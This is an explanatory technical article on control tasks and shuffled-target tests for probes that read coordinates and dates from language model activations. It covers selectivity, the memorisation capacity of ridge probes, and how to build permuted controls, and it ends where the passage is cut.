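# Control tasks and shuffled-target tests for probes that predict coordinates and dates

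## What a coordinate or date probe measures, and where control tasks come from

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Probing means training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, on these activations to predict some property of the text, such as the grammatical category of a word or the latitude of the city that a name refers to. If the probe predicts the property well for items outside its training set, researchers have often concluded that the language model represents the property.

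That conclusion can be wrong, because the probe trains on the correct answers. A good score may come from structure in the activations, from the probe's capacity to fit whatever answers it receives, or from both. A control task measures the probe's share. The researcher keeps the activations and the kind of probe, replaces the correct answers with random ones, trains again and compares the scores. The idea comes from 2019 work on grammar, where the answers are labels from a short list. Latitudes, longitudes and years are continuous, so applying the idea to them takes some care.

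### The places, the people and the activations

The best-known coordinate and date probes come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024). Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of entities with a location or a date in six datasets. The world dataset contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and includes only those whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The United States dataset adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York dataset consists of schools, churches, bridges and housing blocks from the city's open data. The three temporal datasets cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD (up to 350 for each decade); songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

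Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saved each layer's activation at the last token of the name. The last token is the natural place to read because the model has by then processed the whole name, but in "Dallas County, Iowa" that token belongs to the name of the state. About a quarter of the world places had an ending of this sort, and they rewrote them in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". When they divided the data into training and test sets, they kept all New York locations in one complex, such as a university or an airport, in the same set, and did the same with all the works of one artist or author.

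For a dataset of *n* entities this procedure yields a matrix *A* with *n* rows and as many columns as the activation has numbers, which is 4,096 for the smallest model and 8,192 for the largest. The targets form a second matrix *Y*, with one column for a year and two for latitude and longitude. The probe is a ridge regression, that is, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

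Each column of the weight matrix *W* holds one weight for every number in the activation. To predict a latitude, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions respond less to the activation.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training entities, without using the test entities. For each λ, this method removes one entity, fits the probe to the rest and predicts the missing entity, then repeats this for every entity. It keeps the λ with the smallest average squared error. All the errors for a given λ can be computed from a single fit to the whole training set. If $H = A(A^TA+\lambda I)^{-1}A^T$ is the matrix that turns training targets into fitted values, the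 leave-one-out error for entity *i* equals its error in that fit divided by $1 - H_{ii}$. Standard software, including *RidgeCV* in the Python library scikit-learn, uses this shortcut by default.

### What the score measures

The usual score is held-out R², which compares the probe's squared error on the test items with the spread of the test items around their own mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

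A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that predicts the test mean for every item scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, the true values are 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 2, 2 and 2 score 0, while predictions of 3, 2 and 1 score −3. A probe that has learned nothing useful usually scores slightly below 0, because the best constant it can learn to predict is the mean of its training items, which differs a little from the test mean. For places, *r2_score* averages the latitude and longitude scores with equal weight by default.

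R² has no unit, and it is easy to overestimate a probe's accuracy from it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated part of the work on the released data and also reported errors in years and kilometres. A probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with an R² of 0.78 for year of death had a median error of 95 years. On a subset of the world places, where the probe's R² was about 0.9, half its predictions were more than 750 kilometres from the true location. A probe can make errors this large and still account for most of the variance because the targets span nearly three millennia or the whole globe.

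The scores that Gurnee and Tegmark published for linear probes, at a layer 60% of the way through each model, are these:

| Dataset | Entities | Target | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
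| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores rise with model size on every dataset, and they rise through roughly the first half of the layers before leveling off. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, but it did little better than the linear probe. On the largest model it scored 0.926 for world places and 0.839 for historical figures, and on New York it scored 0.312, which was worse than the linear probe. They took these results as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

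These 2023 results come from models that are now old, but they matter here because later work keeps returning to them. The numbers are sound, and the dispute is about what they are evidence for. On the smallest model, Barenholtz obtained 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, against the published 0.88 and 0.79. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-ran the New York probe on the same model and got 0.218, against the original 0.219.

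### Why a high R² does not settle the matter

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves acknowledged that their linear probes, which have 4,096 to 8,192 weights for each output, leave room for "substantial memorization". The number of test items in Barenholtz's replication implies that about a fifth of each dataset is held out, which leaves some 31,700 world places for training. An unpenalised linear fit with 8,192 weights to that many items will on average reproduce about a quarter of the variance of its training targets, even if those targets are random numbers. The ridge penalty reduces that share, and scoring on held-out entities prevents the probe from getting credit for simply memorising its training items. Neither precaution measures how much of the final score depends on the probe's flexibility.

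Gurnee and Tegmark addressed the doubt in other ways. They trained probes on a much smaller number of principal components of the activations. They also left whole countries or centuries out of training, partly because a probe could estimate latitude from country membership alone. They did not report how the same probe scores when the coordinates or dates are deliberately wrong.

Garg's study also shows how little R² conveys on its own. He trained regressors only on counts of the two-, three- and four-character strings in each name, without a language model. These spelling regressors reached a test R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.60 for historical figures and 0.33 for New York (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The published New York score for the largest Llama-2 model, 0.359, lies inside that interval, and the smallest model's 0.219 lies below it. The world score of 0.911 is far above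 its spelling baseline, but the New York score is not. Gurnee and Tegmark had offered the New York score as a hint that larger models might come to hold detailed maps of single cities.

A spelling baseline changes the probe's input but keeps the true coordinates, so it measures how well the coordinates can be predicted from the spelling of the names. A different test is needed to measure how much of the score a flexible probe could also reach if very different coordinates were assigned to the same activations. That test keeps the activations as input and changes the target coordinates.

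### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes that predict grammatical properties. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English sentences. Their argument depends on the distinction between a word type, which is an item of vocabulary, and a word token, which is one occurrence of that item in a text. For example, "the dog chased the cat" contains two tokens of the type "the".

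In Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain account that accompanied the paper, Hewitt explains the difficulty with a camera. A photograph preserves the scene, and a neural network can learn to label it, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images. Activations may likewise preserve the identity of each word, and a probe with enough capacity can then work out the grammar by itself.

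He also gives a toy example. Suppose linguists sort a language's words into three classes, Q, R and S, but the model's representation separates only two, M and N. A probe given only M and N must confuse some of the classes. Real activations carry more information, probably enough for a probe to identify each word. The probe can then memorise each word's class. Its accuracy rises, and the researcher credits the model with a distinction that only the probe makes.

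A control task measures how well a probe can do this. For every word type *v* in the vocabulary, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random, C(*v*), and gave it to every token of that type, whatever its role in the sentence. If the draw gives "dog" the tag for a past-tense verb, then "dog" is a past-tense verb throughout the corpus. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequency, so that common tags stay common and the control has about the same mix of labels as the real task. Two requirements define the construction:

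- Structure: the output for a token is a fixed function of its word type.
- Randomness: the output for each word type is an independent random draw.

Because the tags are drawn at random for the control task, no language model can have learned them from its training text. The task also has structure, since each word keeps the same tag, so a probe that has seen "dog" with its tag in one sentence can reproduce the tag in another. Hewitt and Liang distinguish this from an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave random labels to individual examples to find out whether neural networks can fit pure noise. Those labels have no pattern, so fitting them in training does not help a network predict the labels of new examples. A probe can learn a control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

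The construction also limits any probe's accuracy on the control task. A probe can learn a word type's control label only if that type occurs in its training data, and for all other tokens it has to guess. If *s* is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, the ceiling is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. If 95% of tokens are familiar and a tenth of guesses are right, the ceiling is 95.5%. Running English text repeats most of its words, so the ceiling is rarely a problem. In a dataset where every name occurs only once, however, *s* would be 0 and the ceiling would fall to *c*.

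Hewitt and Liang computed selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, for the same kind of probe on the same representation. High selectivity means the probe does well on real grammar and badly on arbitrary labels, so memorising words is a poor explanation of its success. When selectivity is low, accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. The representation may still encode the property, because a probe that could have memorised the answers may have read them from the representation instead.

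### What the grammar experiments found

Judged by real accuracy alone, the probes on ELMo's first contextual layer are almost impossible to tell apart. The control task separates them, as a selection of Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results makes plain (all figures are percentages or differences between percentages):

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
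| One-layer neural network, default settings | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One-layer neural network, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One-layer neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the neural network beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than twenty points on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags may therefore come only from a greater ability to memorise. But the linear probe also memorises, getting 71.2% of the random labels right in a task with 45 possible answers. We therefore can't assume that a linear probe, including ridge regression, only reports information already in the representation.

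Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. Limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix to 10, or cutting the neural network's hidden units from 1,000 to 10, forces everything the probe uses through ten numbers. This barely reduced the probes' accuracy on real tags but lowered their control accuracy by 7 to 12 points. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not make the neural networks more selective. At a rate of 0.4, the one-layer network's selectivity fell slightly, although the linear probe's rose. Smaller training sets helped in part-of-speech tagging.

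The rank limit has no direct counterpart for coordinates, because a linear probe for latitude and longitude has only two columns of weights and so a rank of at most 2, while a probe for years has rank 1. The flexibility of these probes comes from the number of weights in each column, and the ridge penalty limits it. Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay, the form this penalty takes in their experiments, could produce probes that were both accurate and selective, but only at some strengths, and they found no simple rule for picking one in advance. They also warned that the usual practice of regularising to close the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to secure selectivity. Leave-one-out tuning picks the λ at which the probe best predicts the true coordinates, but does not test whether the probe can still fit arbitrary ones at that λ.

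Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, which scored 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe relies on this. Their results with an untrained network in place of ELMo's contextual layers fit this suggestion. A one-layer neural probe scored 97.1 on the untrained network, slightly above its 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 1.6, compared with 8.8 on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt writes that the result is consistent with the word-identity explanation but does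 not confirm it, and "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. Claims that a model's grasp of geography grows from layer to layer rest on the same kind of comparison.

### From labels to coordinates

Hewitt and Liang already had to adapt their control for their other task, which was to predict the position of the word that each word depends on grammatically. The possible answers run from 1 to the length of the sentence, so a random position fixed in advance might not exist in a shorter sentence. They instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. This kept every answer a valid position in the sentence. The one-layer neural network scored 92.3% on real dependencies and 93.0% on the arbitrary rules, so its selectivity was below zero.

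Coordinates and dates call for a larger change. A part-of-speech tag is either right or wrong, but the score for a coordinate probe has to reflect the size of the error, since placing Lyon in Paris is much closer than placing it in Lima. True coordinates also cluster on land and within countries, and a random draw can preserve or destroy that clustering. A control task for these probes therefore has to specify what replaces a random label when the target is a point on the globe or a year.

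## Deciding what the control should be able to learn: seen and unseen entities

Before choosing what replaces the true coordinates, a researcher has to decide whether a probe could succeed at the control task. In Hewitt and Liang's grammar experiments it could, because most test words had occurred in training with the same random tag. In most coordinate datasets, each entity appears only once. Gurnee and Tegmark removed most repeated names from their United States data, since the country has 31 counties called Washington. Splitting such a dataset puts each entity in either the training set or the test set. If Lyon is in the test set and its control target is a random point in the South Pacific, the training set contains no information about that point.

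A probe trained on this kind of control fails on unseen entities whether or not it has memorised its training items. Its held-out score therefore can't measure memorisation, which the original control task was meant to do.

### Why every probe fails on unseen entities

The argument covers all probes, linear or not. Let *z* be the random target of an unseen entity, with mean μ and variance σ², and let *ŷ* be the probe's prediction. The prediction depends on the entity's activation and on the training data, and *z* is independent of both. The expected squared error is then

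$$E[(z-\hat{y})^2] = \sigma^2 + E[(\hat{y}-\mu)^2]$$

Predicting the mean for every entity makes the second term zero, which gives an R² of about 0. Any other prediction adds error, so the held-out R² of the control is about $-E[(\hat{y}-\mu)^2]/\sigma^2$, which is never positive. Shuffling the true coordinates instead of drawing new ones makes the training and test targets slightly dependent, because a value that goes to a training entity can't also go to a test entity, but this makes no practical difference with tens of thousands of entities.

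In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026), probes predicted individual people's brain responses to words from a language model's activations, with a correlation of 0.183 between prediction and response. After the researchers shuffled which response belonged to which word, the correlation over ten permutations was 0.001. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image-generating models, explains that held-out performance on permuted targets should stay at chance if arbitrary targets do not generalise. A result near zero is still a useful check on the code, because a clearly positive one would reveal a fault, such as test rows that were also in the training set. However, the check does not measure a probe's capacity, since high-capacity and low-capacity probes pass it equally easily.

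Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained linear probes on two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, to predict twelve properties of text. Seven were categories such as parts of speech, and for these the training and test texts shared their vocabulary. The other five were continuous statistics, such as log token frequency or the log probability that one token follows another. For these, they split the tokens, pairs and triples between training and test so that no test item had occurred in training, and gave each item a random value as its control target. They note in an appendix that a probe can do well on the category controls by memorising words, but that memorising training items does not help it on the continuous controls.

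The real continuous tasks remain learnable because different items share parts. Wang and colleagues kept only test pairs and triples whose components had occurred in training, which left 451 of 1,035 held-out pairs. Place names also share parts. True coordinates vary with those parts, as Garg's spelling baselines showed, but random targets do not.

Wang and colleagues compute selectivity in the same way for all twelve properties, and describe it as discounting what a probe can gain by memorising a label for each input. That description fits the category tasks, but held-out scores on the continuous tasks include no gain from memorisation, so subtracting a control score of about zero barely changes them. For example, a world-places probe with an R² of 0.88 and a control score of −0.01 has a selectivity of 0.89, but the extra 0.01 is not evidence about geography.

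### The memorising probe and its counterpart for coordinates

An objection to control tasks that predates most coordinate probing implies the same limit. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed with Hewitt and Liang that probes need baselines but disputed the requirements of structure and randomness. Giving every occurrence of a word the same tag removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and drawing the tags at random removes any regularity across words. They argued that the resulting task is rather trivial, with a known best solution that needs no learned weights. This solution gives each word seen in training its training tag and every other word the most common tag, and it reaches the ceiling that Hewitt and Liang described.

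When the score is squared error rather than accuracy, the best guess for an unseen item is the mean target rather than the most common label. The ideal solution to a random-coordinate control therefore returns the stored target for a seen entity and the mean target for an unseen one. Its average squared error is 0 on seen entities and σ², the target variance, on unseen ones. If a share *u* of test items have unseen entities, its R² is about 1 − *u*. In a dataset that lists each place once, *u* is 1, so the maximum R² is 0.

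Pimentel and colleagues also asked why researchers should penalise memorisation at all. Selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, yet knowing a language partly consists of having memorised its words. The objection is even stronger for geography, because no rule yields the latitude of Lyon, so a language model that encodes it must have learned it from its training text. A test of a coordinate probe therefore needs to show whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. Testing on unseen entities shows this for individual coordinates, but the probe may still have learned something broader from the true coordinates in its training set, such as where each country lies.

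Pimentel and colleagues proposed treating probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that the activation reveals about the property. Researchers should then always use the probe that predicts best, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate. This removes the distinction between learning the task and finding the information in the representation. But they point out that a model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. Likewise, the name "Lyon" already identifies one city and its coordinates, so by this measure the activation could add nothing to the name. They conclude that the useful notion is how easily a probe can extract the information, and concede that they have no definition of it. A coordinate probe addresses this notion only roughly, by restricting the probe to a linear map and testing it on names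 it has not seen. The flexibility of that linear map therefore still matters, and researchers can calculate it for ridge regression.

### What a linear probe scores on random targets

Suppose a probe without a penalty has *p* features, *n* training entities and an intercept, with *p* smaller than *n* − 1. Once their mean is subtracted, the targets form a vector in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. The probe can reproduce only the part of this vector that lies in the *p* dimensions its features span, and the training R² is that part's share of the vector's squared length. A shuffled vector has no preferred direction on average, so its expected training R² is *p*/(*n* − 1).

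This argument holds for any distribution of activations, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that when the targets are normally distributed, the training R² follows a beta distribution with this mean.

The score on unseen entities requires more assumptions. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for features that are isotropic and Gaussian, that is, normally distributed with the same variance in every direction and no correlations. When the targets are pure noise, the probe's weights are pure noise too, and they spread its predictions around the mean. For *p* up to *n* − 2, this raises the expected squared error from σ² to σ²(1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1)). The two null scores are therefore

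$$R^2_{\text{training}} \approx \frac{p}{n-1}, \qquad R^2_{\text{unseen}} \approx -\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

When *p* is at least *n* + 2, many sets of weights fit the training targets perfectly. Belkin and colleagues take the set with the smallest squared length, which is also where ridge regression ends up as its penalty shrinks to zero. The score on unseen entities is then about −*n*/(*p* − *n* − 1). For the 4,096 features of the smallest Llama-2 model, the formulas give these values:

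| Training entities | Control R², training entities | Control R², unseen entities |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 2,400 | 1 | −1.42 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | −4.54 |
| 31,668 | 0.13 | −0.15 |

The last row corresponds to four fifths of the 39,585 world places. Without a penalty, a linear probe could reproduce about 13% of the variance of arbitrary training coordinates. Under the beta distribution, that figure has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across random draws, so a single shuffle would give a good estimate.

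With 200 training entities, the probe fits every random target exactly. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) makes the same point with the case of as many variables as observations, where the R² in the sample is 1 even if the variables predict nothing in the population. The probe's score of −0.05 on unseen entities does not reveal this, and it is closer to zero than the −0.15 of the probe that can fit only an eighth of the noise. Someone who saw only the control scores on unseen entities would rank the two probes' capacity to memorise in the wrong order.

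The scores are worst when the number of entities is close to the number of features. Some directions in the activations then have almost no measured variance among the training entities, and fitting the noise requires huge weights on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, attributes the peak in error to these directions. A sample size in this range can produce a control score of −4.54.

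Negative control scores inflate selectivity. Subtracting −0.15 from the published 0.88 for world places would give 1.03, above the R² of a perfect probe, and subtracting −4.54 would give more than 5. The increase comes entirely from the control probe fitting noise. Pimentel and colleagues complained that selectivity penalises memorisation, but selectivity can rise with memorisation when an unregularised linear probe is tested on unseen entities. Reducing the training set made Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes more selective, but here it can also raise selectivity merely by making the control score worse.

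### The ridge penalty and effective degrees of freedom

Activations of real language models are far from isotropic, with a few directions accounting for much of their variance. For an unpenalised probe, however, the training formula holds for any features. With fewer features than entities, the formula for unseen entities also holds when Gaussian features are correlated, because least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the features.

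Unusual entities harm prediction more than correlations do. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) derives the expected R² under leave-one-out testing for any given set of observations, without assuming Gaussian predictors. The result depends on leverage, the diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ of the matrix that turns training targets into fitted values. For an unpenalised probe, leverage measures how far an entity's fitted value moves when its own target changes by one unit. When an entity has a leverage of 0.9, its own target almost determines its fitted value, and a probe trained on the other entities predicts it badly.

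If all entities have equal leverage, Tipton's formula also gives −0.15 for random targets with 31,668 entities and 4,096 features. Uneven leverage increases the loss. Tipton accounts for this by dividing the loss by an efficiency factor, which is 1 when leverage is even and smaller otherwise. In an example with 100 observations and 10 predictors, skewed predictors lowered the factor to 0.75, and skewed, correlated predictors lowered it to 0.55. At a factor of 0.5, the control score for the world places would be about −0.30. A strongly negative control score may therefore be due more to a few unusual place names than to the number of weights.

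With a ridge penalty, the unequal directions matter a great deal. Let $d_j$ be the singular values of the activation matrix, which measure how much the training activations extend along each of its principal directions. Ridge regression reproduces only the fraction $h_j = d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$ of whatever part of the targets lies along direction *j*. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives the sum of these fractions as the effective degrees of freedom of the fit:

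$$\mathrm{tr}\,H = \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}$$

Here tr *H* is the trace of *H*, the sum of its diagonal entries. Without a penalty, every fraction is 1 and their sum is *p*. As λ grows, the fractions for directions with small singular values shrink toward 0 first.

The training R² on random targets follows directly. Along direction *j* the fit leaves a fraction 1 − $h_j$ of the target unexplained, which in squared terms is (1 − $h_j$)². It therefore accounts for 1 − (1 − $h_j$)² = 2$h_j$ − $h_j$² of the squared length. Random targets have on average the same squared length along every direction, so for large *n* the expected score is

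$$R^2_{\text{training}} \approx \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H - \mathrm{tr}\,H^2}{n}$$

*A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) lists three definitions of degrees of freedom, and the numerator is the largest of them. Without a penalty, *H*² equals *H* and the formula reduces to *p*/*n*.

Two invented spectra show how much the spectrum's shape affects a probe with 4,096 weights. If all 4,096 directions have $d_j^2$ equal to λ, each fraction is one half, the effective degrees of freedom are 2,048, and a fit to 31,668 random targets has an expected R² of 0.097. If 100 directions instead have $d_j^2$ equal to 100λ and the other 3,996 have λ/100, the effective degrees of freedom fall to about 139 and the expected R² to 0.006.

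The number of weights thus gives only an upper limit on what a ridge probe can memorise, such as the 13% for the world places. The actual figure depends on λ and the spectrum of the activations. In Tipton's simulations, correlated or heavy-tailed predictors lower the effective number of parameters, and a formula that assumes uncorrelated predictors can overstate it by a factor of two. A researcher who has the activation matrix can avoid such assumptions by computing both traces from its singular values and λ. Anyone judging a published probe should look for tr *H* and λ beside the R², since a control that tunes its own penalty on shuffled targets may end up with a different λ.

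### Scoring the control on its training entities

The simplest way to measure memorisation with a random-target control is to score the probe on the entities it was trained on. For ridge regression with a fixed λ, the formula gives the expected result without any shuffling, so a run serves mainly to check the code. There is no comparable formula for a nonlinear probe, such as the network with 256 hidden units that Gurnee and Tegmark tried, so the researcher has to train the network on random targets and record how well it fits them.

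This training score should be compared with the training score on the true coordinates. Subtracting it from the real held-out score would mix how well the probe fits items it has seen with how well it predicts new ones. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) turns the comparison of matching scores into a significance test. The test shuffles the targets many times, refits the model after each shuffle and checks whether the R² for the true pairing exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled values. The paper also notes that a small true R² just above that threshold may go with poor predictions, even though it is statistically significant.

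The comparison is no longer useful once an unpenalised probe has enough features to fit any set of targets. With 200 entities and 4,096 features, the probe scores 1 on the true coordinates and on every shuffle. This shows that the probe could have memorised its training targets, but it does not cast doubt on a good score on unseen entities.

Suppose the true targets are a noiseless linear function of 4,096 isotropic features, and the probe trains on 2,400 entities. The probe can fit any random targets for those entities perfectly. But when it trains on the true targets, its expected R² on unseen entities is about *n*/*p*, or 0.59, by the theorem of Belkin and colleagues, and all of that comes from a real relation between features and targets. A low training score on random targets shows only that the probe can't store arbitrary values well. A probe with few degrees of freedom may still get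 its held-out score from coarse differences between regions.

### Holding out contexts instead of entities

To reproduce the setup of the grammar experiments, the researcher needs several activations for each entity. For example, the name "Lyon" can follow "She was born in", "The train stopped at" and "He opened a restaurant in". Every occurrence gets the same random target. The researcher trains the probe on some of the contexts and tests it on the others, so the test uses new activations of entities that were in the training set. The probe can then succeed on the control by recognising Lyon and returning the stored target.

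The varying text must come before the name, because these language models process text from left to right and words after the name can't change the activation at its last token. Gurnee and Tegmark varied the text before each name to test how much prompts affect the true-coordinate probe. Their variants included an empty prompt, a question about the place's latitude and longitude, and ten random tokens. The question made little or no difference to the R², while the random tokens lowered it noticeably. A control could train on some of these variants and test on the rest. If the variants barely change the activation, this is effectively a test on the training data, so the choice of contexts determines how demanding the control is.

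The number of entities matters more than the number of contexts. Ten contexts for each of the 39,585 world places yield almost 400,000 activations, but the control still consists of 39,585 arbitrary latitudes, and a linear probe has only 4,096 weights and an intercept to reproduce them. Even if context did not change the activations at all, the expected R² would be only *p*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.10, where *n* now counts entities. Variation between contexts can only lower it. A linear probe therefore cannot memorise most of the targets in a dataset of this size, and a control score of 0.08 would be close to the maximum.

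With 3,000 entities the probe has more weights than targets to store. It can fit all of them exactly, and its score in new contexts depends on how much the activation of a name shifts from one context to another. A rough calculation is possible for isotropic Gaussian features if the probe trains on the average activation of each entity. Let *r* be the variance between contexts divided by the variance between entities. The control's R² in a new context is then about

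$$1 - \frac{rn}{p-n-1}$$

For *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.73 with 3,000 entities and 0.97 with 1,000. With fewer entities, the probe can fit the noise with smaller weights, which respond less to a change of context. Real activations will give different figures, but the gap from 0.10 is large enough to remain even if these estimates are considerably off.

A small set of entities lets a probe learn the control task, but the probe can also memorise the true coordinates of 3,000 places seen in training. The real and control scores may then both approach 1, leaving selectivity near zero whether or not the activations encode geography. A stronger regularisation penalty or fewer features can lower the control score while leaving the real task solvable.

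The real score in this comparison must come from the same split as the control, with familiar entities in new contexts. This score measures something different from the R² on unseen entities and will usually be higher, so a paper that includes both should report them separately.

### Giving the probe fewer features

Limiting the number of features directly reduces a linear probe's capacity to memorise. With *k* features and 31,668 training entities, its expected R² on random training targets is about *k*/31,667, which is 0.013 for 400 features and 0.001 for 40. Such a probe can memorise almost no arbitrary information, provided the researcher did not use the coordinates to select the features. Choosing the 40 features out of 4,096 that correlate best with latitude would restore some of that capacity.

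Gurnee and Tegmark met this condition by using principal components, the successive directions in which the activations vary most, which can be found without coordinates or dates. They projected the activations of each dataset onto the *k* largest components, trained the probe on those *k* numbers and compared its test scores with those of the full probe over a range of *k*. They aimed to reduce the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would leave roughly 4 to 40 weights for the smallest model.

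Gurnee and Tegmark recorded R² and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of predictions and true values. As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². With few components, a probe could put places roughly in order from south to north, or people from early to late, but its predicted degrees and years were still well off. They took this gap as further evidence that the models represent space and time explicitly. In their view, the relevant directions carry enough variance to be among the top dozen components, and the probe needs the additional weights to convert the model's coordinate system into degrees and years. They also observed that the first several components mainly separated types of entity, which would explain why the probe needs more than a few.

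The experiment limits the probe's capacity effectively, and a good score with a few dozen components is hard to attribute to memorized noise. However, it is not a control task, because the targets were always the true coordinates and dates. It does not measure how well the same probe would fit arbitrary values, at small *k* or with all the features. The difference between the reduced and full probes does not measure this either, because discarding components removes both capacity and information. A drop in R² may mean that the full probe was overfitting or that the discarded components held real geographic detail.

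Repeating the fit with random targets at each *k* and scoring it on the training entities would add the missing measurement with little extra work. The rank correlations would still need another comparison. A few components that separate Europe from South America, or antiquity from the twentieth century, are enough to put most entities in approximately the right order, even if the activations contain no information about positions within a continent or dates within a period.

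## Building permuted coordinates and entity-specific random targets

Both ways of building a control start from a table with one row for each entity. A permuted-coordinate control shuffles the real coordinates or dates among the rows. An entity-specific random target is a new value that the researcher draws once for each row. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random grammatical tags in the same order, first drawing a tag for each distinct word and then labelling the whole corpus from that list. Working from a list prevents the easy mistake of drawing a new value for every activation. Lyon would then have ten different targets in ten prompts, and a probe could not succeed by recognising Lyon.

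### Permuting the real coordinates

The permutation takes four steps:

1. List every entity once, with its latitude and longitude or its year.
2. Put the coordinates in a random order and assign them to the entities in that order, moving each latitude and longitude as a pair.
3. Copy each entity's new target to all its activations.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new targets.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) used randomly permuted city coordinates as its control. Permuting keeps the same set of coordinates, so their mean, spread and clusters on land don't change. A probe that predicts one constant location therefore makes the same average error on the real and permuted targets.

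On average, a random permutation assigns one entity in the whole dataset its own coordinates, and it assigns some others coordinates in their own country by chance. The researcher should keep these matches. Redrawing until every entity is far from its true location would make the control targets depend on the true ones, because no entity could then receive a target near its true location.

Shuffling latitudes and longitudes separately creates places that don't exist in the data, such as a point in the South Atlantic with Lima's latitude and Lyon's longitude. For ridge regression, the expected control R² is the same with separate or joint shuffling, because the formula for the weights treats each column of *Y* separately and the latitude score therefore depends only on the arrangement of the latitudes. The pairing matters when the score is a distance in kilometres, or when a nonlinear probe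 predicts both numbers from shared hidden units. Joint shuffling takes no extra work, so it is the better default.

The same applies to other targets that belong together. If a probe predicts both the birth and death years of historical figures, shuffling the two separately would give some people a death year earlier than their birth year. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control of this kind for labels that change along a sequence. Each sequence receives the complete series of labels from another sequence. On Dyck, a bracket-matching task, position in the sequence alone allows an accuracy of 0.2423. The control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while the real probes reached 1.000.

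### Drawing a new value for each entity

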